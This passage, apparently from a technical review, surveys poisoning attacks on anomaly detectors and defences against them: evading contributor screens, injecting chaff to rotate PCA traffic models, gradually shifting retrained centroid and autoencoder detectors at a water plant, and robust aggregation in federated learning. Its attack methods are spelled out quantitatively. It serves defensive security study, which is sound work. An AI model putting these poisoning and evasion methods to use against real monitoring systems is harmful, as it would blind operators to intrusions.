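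AUROR's false-positive rate is unclear. Marchal and colleagues report 0.3% for the week of 14–20 September, or about 56 rejections among the 18,736 contributions. But in the comparison without an attacker, AUROR rejected 568 of the 3,149 contributions from one day of that week, or 18%. The higher figure is more plausible because it also matches the precision in the attack tests.

Both screens changed the pooled model much less than robust counting did. The average change was 0.26 categories with AUROR and 0.14 with the envelope, even though the envelope rejected 241 honest contributions that day. Only one pair moved by three categories under the envelope, and none moved further. This comparison favours screening, because a screen that rejected nobody would not change the model at all. Still, it shows that the operator could lose hundreds of contributions without much change to the model.

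### Three months without a known attack

From 5 July to 5 October 2020, Marchal and colleagues ran the screen on an experimental version of PLD that received more than 40,000 contributions a day. They had trained the envelope on over 250,000 contributions from one week in June, with the setting at 0.001, and did not retrain it. The screen rejected 20 to 80 contributions a day, about 40 on average. These contained 0.02% to 0.15% of all launches.

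The rejection rate showed no trend over the three months, although it fluctuated more from mid-July to early August, perhaps because of holidays. A screen that needs little retraining takes less work to run and gives attackers fewer chances to poison its training data. But the trial could not measure how well the screen detected poisoning, because the researchers expected none and treated the rejected contributions as false positives.

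Most of the rejected contributions came from computers that the screen rejected only once. A few dozen computers were rejected 10 to 45 times, and Marchal and colleagues examined 20 of them:

| What they found | Computers |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Rare but harmless software that launches many processes | 4 |
| PLD software newly installed | 3 |
| New software, updates and troubleshooting | 3 |
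| Penetration testing, in which security staff imitate an attack | 2 |
| A fault that launched the same process over and over | 1 |
| Unusual work, such as analysing malware | 1 |
| Nothing abnormal | 1 |

Rejecting the faulty computer, the two undergoing penetration tests and the one doing unusual work probably helped the detector. A penetration tester may start the same pairs of programs as a real intruder, and a few hundred such launches could make a rare pair look ordinary on every other computer. Rejecting contributors can therefore protect sensitivity even when nobody is trying to poison the data.

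### The cost to unusual but honest computers

The other 16 computers showed no sign of malicious activity. If the operator keeps rejecting a server, the pooled model may never learn that server's maintenance tasks, and the server's owner may get an alarm each time they run. The average category change hides this problem because it affects only a few contributors. New installations and software updates cause a similar problem, at least until enough other computers run the same programs.

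Marchal and colleagues see an advantage in leaving such behaviour out, since a stricter model may catch stealthier attacks. To reduce the resulting false alarms, they suggest lists of permitted launches or separate models for groups such as servers. However, an intruder can use a permitted launch without raising an alarm. A separate model for servers would compare them with more similar machines, but its pool would be smaller, so each dishonest server would have more influence.

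The screen also does not limit how much one computer can contribute. All 18 features are shares of a contribution's own launches, so a computer can supply a quarter of the pool and still pass if its mix of categories looks normal. In the trial, the rejected contributions were smaller than average.

An attacker who knows about the screen could exploit those shares. Marchal and colleagues' attackers calculated their false counts to fool the pooled model but did not try to look normal to the envelope. An attacker could try to do so by adding harmless-looking launches. To reduce the share of 1,630 false launches to the usual honest level of 0.00001, a single computer would have to report about 163 million launches, which any limit on volume would catch. Split among 50 computers, the same attack would need about 3.3 million launches from each. That is still very high, but one honest computer in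 the earlier pool reported 5.6 million. The envelope probably tolerates shares somewhat above the usual level, so the attacker might need fewer added launches.

Shen and colleagues tested attackers who held back to avoid detection by AUROR. On the handwritten digits, with 20% of users malicious and only 14% of each one's data poisoned, AUROR detected none of the malicious users. The attack succeeded 34% of the time, which they regard as a failure for the attacker. That rate might be enough for an intruder who needs to get past a detector only once.

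Leaving category 1 out of the features gives attackers another way to evade the screen. The screen presumably takes its categories from the previous day's pooled model. If so, once an attacker has moved a launch into category 1, further false reports of that launch don't affect any of the 18 features, so the attacker can keep it there without triggering the screen.

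## A median-based detector for backbone network traffic

A backbone network carries internet traffic between cities, and nearly every link is busy all the time. If the links are treated as contributors, each reports a sizeable number at every interval, whereas most computers report nothing about a rare process launch. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a well-known detector for such networks and built a robust replacement, ANTIDOTE. It uses the median and the MAD both to learn how traffic normally varies and to set the alarm threshold.

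### Normal directions in link traffic

The detector they attacked comes from *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004). It looks for sudden changes in the traffic between two network nodes, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, which floods its target. Measuring the traffic between every pair of nodes was too expensive for many operators, so the detector uses only the total volume on each link. A flood raises the volume on every link along its path, but the rise on any one link can be too small to see among the other traffic.

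The detector therefore looks at how the links vary together. Most of them get busier by day and quieter at night, so a rise on all of them at nine in the morning is normal, while the same rise on three of them may not be. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such shared patterns:

1. It subtracts each link's average from its readings.
2. It finds the direction in which the readings vary most. A direction is a fixed combination of links, for instance all links rising together.
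3. It finds the direction at right angles to the first in which the remaining variance is greatest, and continues until there are as many directions as links.
4. The operator treats the first few directions as normal and the rest as anomalous.

Lakhina and colleagues went through the directions in order and stopped at the first one on which the traffic strayed more than three standard deviations from its mean. They classed that direction and all later ones as anomalous. In each of their three data sets, this left four normal directions, although the networks had 41 or 49 links.

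The detector splits each new set of readings into a part along the normal directions and a residual, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold called the Q-statistic. Its formula uses the variances along the anomalous directions and assumes normally distributed traffic. Lakhina and colleagues thought their traffic was reasonably close to normally distributed but had not checked carefully.

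The detector worked well on unpoisoned data. It flagged 21 of the 26 large anomalies that a separate analysis of the traffic between nodes had found in three weeks of data, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It raised 11 false alarms in about 3,000 intervals, ten of them on the noisier of the two networks.

The same study also identified the property that attackers would later exploit. Because PCA follows variance, the normal directions tend to line up with the paths whose traffic varies most, and a flood on such a path leaves a smaller residual. Lakhina and colleagues give a condition under which a flood is certain to raise an alarm:

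size of the flood > 2δ / s

Here δ is the threshold for the length of the residual, and s is the part of a flood of size 1 that falls outside the normal directions. If s is 1, the whole flood appears in the residual. A flood of any size can go unnoticed if s is close enough to 0. Anyone who can make a path's traffic vary more can reduce s.

### How added variance hides a flood

A hypothetical network with two links, A and B, shows the effect. Their traffic rises and falls together over the day. With A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, the readings form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 10 units along it and 1 unit across it. PCA treats the diagonal as the direction of normal traffic, and the residual is a reading's distance from that line.

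A flood that passes only over B moves the reading straight up, away from the diagonal. The Q-statistic sets the threshold at 3.3 units from the diagonal for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the legitimate traffic is at its average, a flood on B crosses the threshold once it exceeds 4.7 units.

Now suppose someone adds bursts of 30 units to link B in 10% of the training intervals. The bursts stretch the cloud upwards, which turns the direction of greatest variance about 20 degrees towards B. A flood on B then lies largely along the direction the detector treats as normal, so less of it appears in the residual.

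The turn also raises the threshold. The learned direction no longer matches the ordinary daily rise and fall in traffic, so part of that variation ends up in the residual, along with part of the bursts. The residual variance grows from 1 to 27, and legitimate traffic accounts for nearly half of that. As a result, a flood on B must exceed about 44 units to raise an alarm. This is a form of masking, but the bursts have also changed the direction in which the detector measures the spread.

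### Poisoning a week of traffic

Rubinstein and his co-authors tested such attacks on recorded traffic from Abilene, a backbone that linked universities across the United States. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an early account of the work, describes a network of 12 nodes and 54 links, counting each direction separately and including the links on which traffic entered and left. Each link had a reading every five minutes, or 2,016 a week.

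The simulated attacker controlled one node and planned a flood from it to another. During the week before the flood, while the detector was collecting training data, the attacker sent extra traffic, called chaff, along the same path. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that they let the attacker add traffic up to a link's capacity but not delay or remove anyone else's. The attacker also did not falsify the links' reports, because a forged report might have given the attack away.

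They compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random. A locally informed attacker could see the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is impossible in practice but gives an idea of the worst case.

Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. In the 2008 experiments, chaff that increased the traffic along the path by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%. Huang and colleagues report a slightly larger effect for a locally informed attacker. The same 10% of added traffic raised the miss rate from 3.67% to 28%, which lowered sensitivity from about 96% to 72%. Most floods still raised an alarm, but an attacker who could make a few attempts had a good chance of getting one through.

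In 2008, Rubinstein and colleagues tried treating more directions as normal and found that it did not help against these attacks. Each direction added to the normal set also leaves one fewer in which a flood could show up.

Choosing a different threshold does not solve the problem either. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's sensitivity at every false-alarm rate, so it separates the quality of the model from the choice of threshold. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion study, used these curves and found that even small attacks could undermine the detector.

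In the two-link example, the honest daily variation appears in the residual after the poisoning. To flag a flood of 12 units, the operator would therefore have to lower the threshold until about 30% of honest intervals raised an alarm.

### Poisoning that grows from week to week

Operators retrain such a detector regularly as traffic changes. In the multi-week experiments, the detector was retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding all the intervals it had flagged. This cleaning should keep large amounts of chaff out of the training data, so the attacker started with a little and added more each week. Each retrained model classified slightly more chaff as normal than the one before.

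Rubinstein and colleagues found that an attacker who raised traffic volumes by 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The increase compounds to about 16%, more than in the one-week attack, but no week looks very different from the last.

Huang and colleagues later compared chaff that grew by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed floods rose significantly within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to reach the same result but were harder to notice. The cleaning step depends on the model it is meant to protect, so it weakens as the poisoning succeeds.

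### Replacing the variance in two places

Like the PCA detector, ANTIDOTE learns a few normal directions, calculates a residual and compares it with a threshold. It differs in how it chooses the directions and sets the threshold.

ANTIDOTE finds the directions with PCA-GRID, a method that Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira (2007) proposed in *Algorithms for Projection-Pursuit Robust Principal Component Analysis*. Ordinary PCA picks the direction along which the projected readings have the largest variance. Projection pursuit replaces the variance with a robust measure of spread, which in ANTIDOTE is the MAD.

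The search is harder than in ordinary PCA because no simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD. The algorithm goes through the variables, here the links, one at a time and adjusts each one's weight in the combination if that increases the MAD. It repeats this process until the improvement becomes marginal or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

For the threshold, ANTIDOTE replaces the Q-statistic with a Laplace distribution fitted to the lengths of the residuals. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. Its median and MAD are enough to determine it, and for a false-alarm rate α the threshold is

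median + MAD × ln(1/(2α)) / ln 2

If the residuals follow a Laplace distribution, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 8.97 MADs above the median. A normal distribution with the same median and MAD would put the threshold at only 4.58 MADs, and 2.1% of anomaly-free intervals would exceed it. In a week of 2,016 intervals, the operator would get about 42 false alarms instead of two.

The next table shows the smallest flood on link B that raises an alarm in the two-link example, with the two changes applied separately and together, when the honest traffic is at its average. The variance-based directions are centred on each link's mean and the MAD-based ones on each link's median.

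| Normal direction has the largest | Threshold | Clean training data | With bursts in 10% of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Q-statistic | 4.7 | 44 |
| Variance | Laplace | 6.0 | 46 |
| MAD | Q-statistic | 4.7 | 32 |
| MAD | Laplace | 6.0 | 12 |

The Laplace threshold does not help if the direction is wrong, because even the median residual is too large. The MAD-based direction turns by only 4 to 5 degrees instead of 20, so a flood on B still stands out. But the bursts stand out too, and inflate the variances in the Q-statistic, which keeps the threshold high. With both changes, the direction is nearly right and the bursts raise the threshold much less.

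Even then, the smallest detectable flood doubles from 6 to 12 units, because 10% contamination still affects both the median and the MAD somewhat. The example has only two links and normally distributed traffic, so its numbers do not predict results on a real network.

### Protection and its price on clean traffic

Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a later account by members of the same group, that the robust detector was resilient to poisoning on the Abilene data. They also report that it had a significantly lower false-positive rate than the original detector when both were poisoned. In the two-link example, the robust detector flags a flood of 12 units with almost no false alarms, whereas the original would raise a false alarm in 30% of honest intervals.

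That comparison does not measure the loss of sensitivity from using a robust detector on clean data. In the example, the Laplace threshold raises the smallest detectable flood on clean data from 4.7 to 6.0 units, or by 28%. It also lowers the false-alarm rate from about one attack-free interval in 1,200 to one in 47,000, because the invented traffic has shorter tails than the Laplace distribution allows for. Both detectors find the diagonal, so they would perform identically if the operator adjusted their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, and a ROC curve would show no loss of sensitivity.

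With a limited amount of data, the MAD also estimates spread less precisely than the standard deviation because of its low efficiency. For 2,016 independent, normally distributed readings, the standard error is about 1.6% for the standard deviation and 2.6% for the scaled MAD. With only ten readings, as in the failed-login example, the same formulas give about 22% and 37%. Readings taken five minutes apart are not independent, so a week of traffic contains less information than 2,016 independent readings would. Still, the loss of precision should be far smaller than in a pool of ten computers.

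The robust detector could also raise false alarms about harmless traffic that occurs only part of the time. Suppose a university copies its archives to another site for two hours every night. The transfer affects only 8% of the intervals, so it has little influence on the MAD along any direction. Ordinary PCA might treat the transfer as a normal pattern if it is large enough, but a detector based on the MAD would probably leave it in the residual and raise an alarm every night. Weekend traffic could also cause false alarms, since weekends make up only 29% of the week.

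### Why medians suit link traffic better than launch counts

The robust rules for process launches took a median across the computers that had reported an event, which for a rare event were only a handful. ANTIDOTE instead takes its medians over time. Each link supplies 2,016 readings a week, and Huang and colleagues note that almost all of Abilene's links carried large volumes in every interval. The median is therefore a typical traffic level rather than zero, and a few poisoned intervals make up only a small share of the values used to compute it.

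The result would have been different if the detector had measured the traffic between each pair of nodes separately. According to Huang and colleagues, a few pairs accounted for most of Abilene's traffic, while many others sent almost nothing most of the time and occasionally produced a large spike. If a pair sends nothing in more than half of the intervals, its median and MAD are both zero, as they were for most computers' counts of rare events. A link's total combines many pairs, so some pairs are usually sending traffic when others are not.

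ANTIDOTE also differs from the robust rules for process launches in that it uses its robust estimates only as a baseline. It calculates the residual from the current interval's raw readings, without taking a median across links or smoothing over time, so a five-minute flood keeps its full size.

However, the breakdown point of one half gives less protection on a network than it appears to, because it applies to the share of intervals that an attacker corrupts. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who insert a limited number of arbitrary records, as spammers do when they write whole messages, from attackers who can alter every record by a limited amount. Chaff is an attack of the second kind, because the attacker can add a little traffic in every interval but cannot control the rest of the reading. An attacker who does this corrupts every interval, so the breakdown point guarantees nothing.

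In one of the 2008 attack methods, the attacker added either no chaff or a fixed amount to each interval, with equal probability. This affects about half of the intervals, which is the MAD's breakdown point. Against ordinary PCA, it was less effective than a method that added more chaff when the link was busier.

The MAD can still make such attacks more expensive. If the added traffic averages μ per interval and arrives in equal bursts in a share p of the intervals, its variance is

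μ² × (1 − p) / p

The variance is 9μ² when bursts occur in 10% of the intervals and μ² when they occur in half of them, so the attacker needs three times as much traffic in the second case to add the same variance. Rare bursts require the least traffic to rotate the directions of ordinary PCA, but they also affect the MAD least. A robust detector therefore gives the attacker a reason to use steadier chaff, which requires more traffic and may be easier to notice in the total volume.

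### Later work on robust components

The Abilene experiments are now more than fifteen years old, and the original detector had problems even without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, another backbone, and found it difficult to tune PCA to work well in practice. A robust estimate of the directions does not remove that difficulty, because the operator still has to decide how many directions to treat as normal.

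Much of the later work uses "robust PCA" to mean a different method, which splits a table of data into one part made up of a few shared patterns and another containing isolated large deviations. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (Paffenroth, Kay and Servi, 2018) applies a version of this method to network packets from a standard set of simulated attacks, and reports low false-positive rates and reasonable sensitivity in three attack scenarios. The paper tests whether the method can find attacks in the data, not whether it can learn a reliable model from poisoned training data. Chaff that follows the same path for weeks may also look more like a shared pattern than an isolated deviation.

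*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) deals with deliberate poisoning more directly, but for models that predict a number. Its method first recovers the directions in which the honest data vary, then uses them to identify and remove poisoned records. ANTIDOTE instead limits the influence of suspicious intervals without deciding which ones are poisoned. Removing poisoned records could restore more of the lost sensitivity if the method identifies them correctly, but like contributor screening, it risks removing unusual honest data too.

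For years, there was little evidence on how contaminated training data affects intrusion detection. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) compares newer detectors on several data sets and claims that nobody in cybersecurity had yet carefully studied robustness to noisy training data. ANTIDOTE is a counterexample unless the claim refers only to accidental contamination. Resistance to random noise is also a weaker requirement than resistance to poisoning, because random noise does not concentrate on the one path where an attacker plans a flood.

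## Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep retraining

Medians and trimmed means protect a detector by discounting extreme values, but an attacker can get around them by avoiding such values. The attacker sends values just inside the range that the current model accepts, waits for the next retraining, and then sends values slightly further out, as simulated attackers did on the Abilene backbone.

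Suppose an operator sets a computer's alarm threshold from its own daily failed logins over the past 30 days. The median is 5 and the threshold is 11.7. An intruder takes over the computer and makes it report between 8 and 11 failed logins on 16 of the next 30 days, which raises no alarm. When the operator recalculates the baseline at the end of the month, the median is at least 8 because most of the 30 values are false.

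### How far a running average can move

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attacker can get against a very simple detector. Online centroid detection represents each observation, such as a web request, as a point x with many coordinates. It treats as normal everything inside a ball of fixed radius r around a centre c, which is the average of the n points in its data window. A point outside the ball raises an alarm. Each new point replaces an old one, and the centre moves accordingly:

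new c = c + (x − old point) / n

The operator can discard the oldest point, a random one, or an imaginary point at the current average. The last option avoids the need to store the data. With a growing window, the detector discards nothing, so n rises by one with each new point.

The attacker does best by placing each false point on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the attack that the detector should learn to accept. If all the arriving points are false, i of them move the centre by D radii, where

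D = i/n for a fixed window, and D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) for a growing one

The result for the fixed window is exact if the detector discards the current average, and holds on average if it discards a random point. If the window starts with 1,000 points, moving the centre by two radii takes 2,000 false points with a fixed window and about 6,400 with a growing one. Moving it by five radii takes 5,000 with a fixed window and about 147,000 with a growing one. A growing window is much safer because each new point moves the centre less, but for the same reason it hardly adapts to legitimate changes in the data.

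Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the new point's nearest neighbour, which keeps the window more varied. In simulations with 100 points, the centre still moved at a steady rate. When the points had many coordinates, it moved faster than when the detector discarded the average.

Honest data give much better protection. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the arriving points. On average, each arrival pushes the centre towards the attack by ν/n radii, while the honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)/n of the distance it has already moved. The two effects cancel out at

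D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected displacement never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 10% can move it by 0.11. To move it by a full radius, an attacker must supply half of the data.

This result assumes that the honest points all lie inside the original ball, that their average stays at the original centre, and that the detector always accepts them. The last assumption is unrealistic, because some honest points fall outside the ball once it has moved. The detector then rejects them and they stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the operator restores a safe version of the model and suspends updates. Provided the honest points are also spread symmetrically around the original centre, the expected displacement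 is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker who controls 10% of the data, a cap of 0.5% gives a limit of 0.117 radii, slightly more than the 0.111 without rejected points. A looser cap of 2.5% gives 0.140.

Even these small distances can be enough for an attack to succeed. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack, with the radius set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball, so by the simpler formula an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated the most distant attack, poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Such a share would be hard to reach on a popular website but easy on a quiet one.

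Replacing the mean with a median would help less here than it does against extreme values, because rejecting points outside the ball already provides much of the protection that a median would. For a single normally distributed measurement and a rejection radius of three standard deviations, an attacker with 10% of the data can move the mean by about 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the median.

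### Retrained detectors in a water plant

A limit on the attacker's share of the data helps little when the attacker controls a sensor, because every reading from that sensor can be false. Industrial control systems face this problem. In a water plant, for example, a controller switches pumps on or off according to a tank's measured level, so a false low reading can make the tank overflow. Many detectors for such plants use an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It is trained only on normal operation, so it should reconstruct attacks badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

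Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* tested whether an attacker could poison an autoencoder that retrains on readings it has accepted. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but could falsify only sensor readings, which the controller and the detector both received. The data came from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore, which recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second.

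The detector caught all ten attacks at their recorded size, even after poisoning. When Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the size of the attacks, four got through, one of them without any poisoning because its error was already below the detection threshold. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of these attacks, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

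A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported successful poisoning on data from the same plant. They tested seven attacks while increasing the number of successive readings that the autoencoder reconstructed together. With two readings at a time, all seven attacks succeeded after one to 11 false sequences. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, also lists the failures. With 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, a simple method that moved the false readings step by step towards the attack still succeeded for six of the seven attacks, using at most 39 false sequences.

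The size of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. In the earlier study, some recorded attacks were far outside the range of the training data. One false water level peaked at 1.81 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. The later study re-created the attacks by altering normal data, because the plant's true readings during the recorded attacks were unavailable. These changes were 83% to 100% of the sensor's normal range. In both studies, experiments with artificial signals also showed that an attacker could disguise larger changes when the false value stayed within the normal range.

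The number of signals does not explain the difference. For two of the attacks, poisoning worked in the later study but failed in the earlier one, even though the models used the same four signals. The training procedures also differed, so attack size may not be the only cause. The earlier result does not show that retraining is safe, since an attacker can choose a smaller change than those recorded at SWaT.

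Both studies fixed the alarm threshold in advance instead of calculating it from training errors. It was usually 0.2, or a fifth of a sensor's normal range, and 0.1 in some tests. In the later study, the detector raised an alarm only if the largest error among the signals exceeded the threshold at every step of a short period, so brief spikes did not trigger it. Poisoning could not move the threshold, so it worked by changing the autoencoder's reconstruction until the attack's error was small enough to avoid an alarm.

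Kravchik and colleagues tried three defences:

- Lowering the threshold made poisoning slower and stopped some attacks. On the SWaT data, they found that it could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, but too low a threshold would eventually cause them.
- Reconstructing more readings together usually forced the attacker to send more false data. The cost was small. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are genuine and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.846 with one reading to between 0.824 and 0.831 with 10 to 40.
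- Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence model side by side made the attacker fool both. On artificial signals, one attack needed eight false sequences against the short model, five against the long one and 62 against the pair.

A real attacker would also face obstacles that don't appear in tests on recorded data. In the tests, the attacker knew everything about the detector, and long attacks give staff more time to notice them. A real plant also responds to false readings, for instance by starting a pump, which may expose the attack or weaken it. For this reason, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues later tested poisoning in a simulated chemical plant.

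### Attack records in a training pool

Bad records can also enter the training data all at once, for instance when somebody mislabels an attack in an archive. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares how this affects 11 detectors. It uses only the SWaT data, in which 12% of the 449,919 records came from attacks, and never updates the detectors after training.

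They contaminated the training data in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal, by adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or by adding noise to normal records. The number of affected records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training pool. The table gives each detector's results with clean training data and its lowest F1 score across the 12 contaminated settings.

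| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Clean sensitivity | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive records | 80% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with that around 20 neighbours | 86% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 80% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single record | 80% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
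| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 77% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 71% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Part of a record outside the main directions of variation | 69% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each signal's value | 66% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the large clusters of records | 61% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
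| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate a record | 58% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MCD | Distance from a trimmed centre | 68% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The scores of the five detectors that did best on clean data fell the most. The isolation forest's score barely fell, but it missed 42% of the attacks even with clean data. With 1% random attack records, the F1 score of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to 0.34. This detector flags records that are far from all its training data, so a few attack records in that data can make similar attacks look normal. In their worst settings, the three neighbour-based detectors missed more than 70% of attacks. Noise made little difference to any detector, although Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level.

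The data split may exaggerate the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except the sequence autoencoder, records taken moments apart could end up in different parts of the split, so an attack record added to the training data could be almost identical to one in the test data. A neighbour-based detector might still flag a future attack of a different kind.

The MCD, the only detector in the comparison based on a trimmed estimate of the centre, lost more performance than ordinary PCA. At most 9.1% of its final training pool was contaminated, far less than a trimmed estimate can withstand in theory. One possible reason is that trimming does not remove attack records that resemble normal operation. The good result for PCA is consistent with its failure on the Abilene backbone, because Ozbek and colleagues, unlike the attackers there, did not tailor the contamination to any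 detector.

Each contaminated model used the threshold that gave it the best F1 score on a separate set of uncorrupted, labelled data that included known attacks. The results therefore show only the damage that contamination does to the model itself. An operator without a trustworthy set of labelled attacks could get worse results.

### Thresholds based on training errors

Without labelled attacks, an operator can set the threshold from the model's errors on its training data. Three simple choices are the largest error, a high percentile, and the median plus a multiple of the MAD. A few corrupted records can shift some of these thresholds much more than others.

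Suppose there are 10,000 training records, and honest errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each corrupted record replaces an honest one and has an error of 50. The MAD rule uses a multiplier of 8.7, which gives it the same threshold as the 99.9th percentile on clean data.

| Corrupted records | Largest error | 99.9th percentile | Median + 8.7 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
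| 0 | about 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 8.4 |

A single corrupted record raises the maximum to 50, and the detector then misses every anomaly with an error below that. Even on clean data, the maximum misses anomalies with errors between 6.9 and 9.6 that the other rules would catch, but it causes fewer false alarms. A plant that checks one reading a second would get about nine false alarms a day, compared with 86 at the 99.9th percentile.

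The 99.9th percentile leaves ten of the 10,000 records above it, so it fails once corrupted records fill those ten places. The 99th percentile leaves 100 records above it, but 1% of clean readings, or 864 a day, would then raise an alarm. With a percentile rule, an operator who wants to withstand a given share of corrupted records must accept false alarms on at least that share of clean readings.

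The median and the MAD avoid this trade-off because they depend mainly on the middle of the distribution. But the false-alarm rate depends on the tail, which has little effect on either estimate. The multiplier of 8.7 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% only because the example specifies an exponential distribution. With the usual multiplier of three, the rate would be 5.9% (about 5,100 alarms a day), the same as for the skewed login counts. If the errors were normally distributed, 8.7 would put the threshold almost three times as far from the median as a 0.1% rate requires, and the detector would miss many moderate anomalies. An operator therefore needs some trustworthy data to choose the multiplier.

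None of the three rules stops gradual poisoning. The corrupted records in the table have large errors because the model has not learned to reproduce them. A patient attacker keeps the error of every poisoned record small. The threshold can then stay the same, as it did in the SWaT experiments, while retraining on those records reduces the model's error on the planned attack.

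## When the plain mean beats the median in federated learning

Sites that cannot pool their raw data can still train an autoencoder or another detector together through federated learning. Training takes many rounds. In each round, sites briefly train the current model on their own data and send a central server an update, which lists the change in every parameter. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the model.

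The standard method, federated averaging, takes a mean of the contributors' updates, usually weighted by how much data each has. An obvious defence against dishonest contributors is to use a median or a trimmed mean instead.

### Robust rules for updates

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the *coordinate-wise median* and the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean*. The coordinate-wise median is the median of the numbers contributors sent for each parameter, computed separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean instead averages those numbers after removing equally many of the highest and lowest.

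Their analysis has m contributors with n records each. A share α of the contributors is *Byzantine*, which means that they may send anything, know the whole system and work together. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, no method can reduce the error below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

Here α/√n is the error that dishonest contributors add, and 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error from nm records. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median's error has an extra term of 1/n, because the median of skewed values differs from their mean. This term shrinks as n grows because each honest update averages over n records, and averages over more records are more symmetrical.

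Ignoring constants, if 1,000 contributors hold 100 records each and 10% of the contributors are dishonest, the error from dishonest contributors is about 0.01, the sampling error is 0.003 and the median's extra error term is 0.01. With 10,000 records each, the extra term shrinks to 0.0001 and hardly matters.

These rates leave out the number of parameters, d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), coordinate-wise rules can have √d times the lowest achievable error if the honest data satisfy only a weak condition on their variance. For a small detector with 2,319 parameters, that factor is about 48.

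Yin and colleagues assume, as is common in the theory of robust estimation, that all honest contributors draw their records from the same distribution. This is seldom true of contributors to an attack detector, because some have seen attacks that others have not.

### Losing a rare class without an attacker

Suppose ten honest contributors train a detector, and one parameter raises the score for a rare attack that only two of them have seen. Those two send 10 for this parameter and the other eight send 0. The mean is 2, but the median is 0. A trimmed mean that drops 20% at each end removes both tens and two of the zeros, so it is also 0. With the median or the trimmed mean, the detector does not learn the attack, and further rounds give the same result.

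In practice, the other eight contributors may send negative values instead of 0. When a classifier that assigns a probability to every class trains on an example, it learns to lower the probability of the classes the example does not belong to. If the eight contributors send −0.5, the mean is 1.6, while the median and the trimmed mean are both −0.5. The robust rules would then train the model to assign a lower probability to the rare attack.

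### When the labels are poisoned

The mean can also do better when some contributors are poisoned, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. In their setting, poisoned contributors run the training software correctly, but any share of their data may have wrong labels. For example, dishonest users of a shared spam filter might mark spam as legitimate mail.

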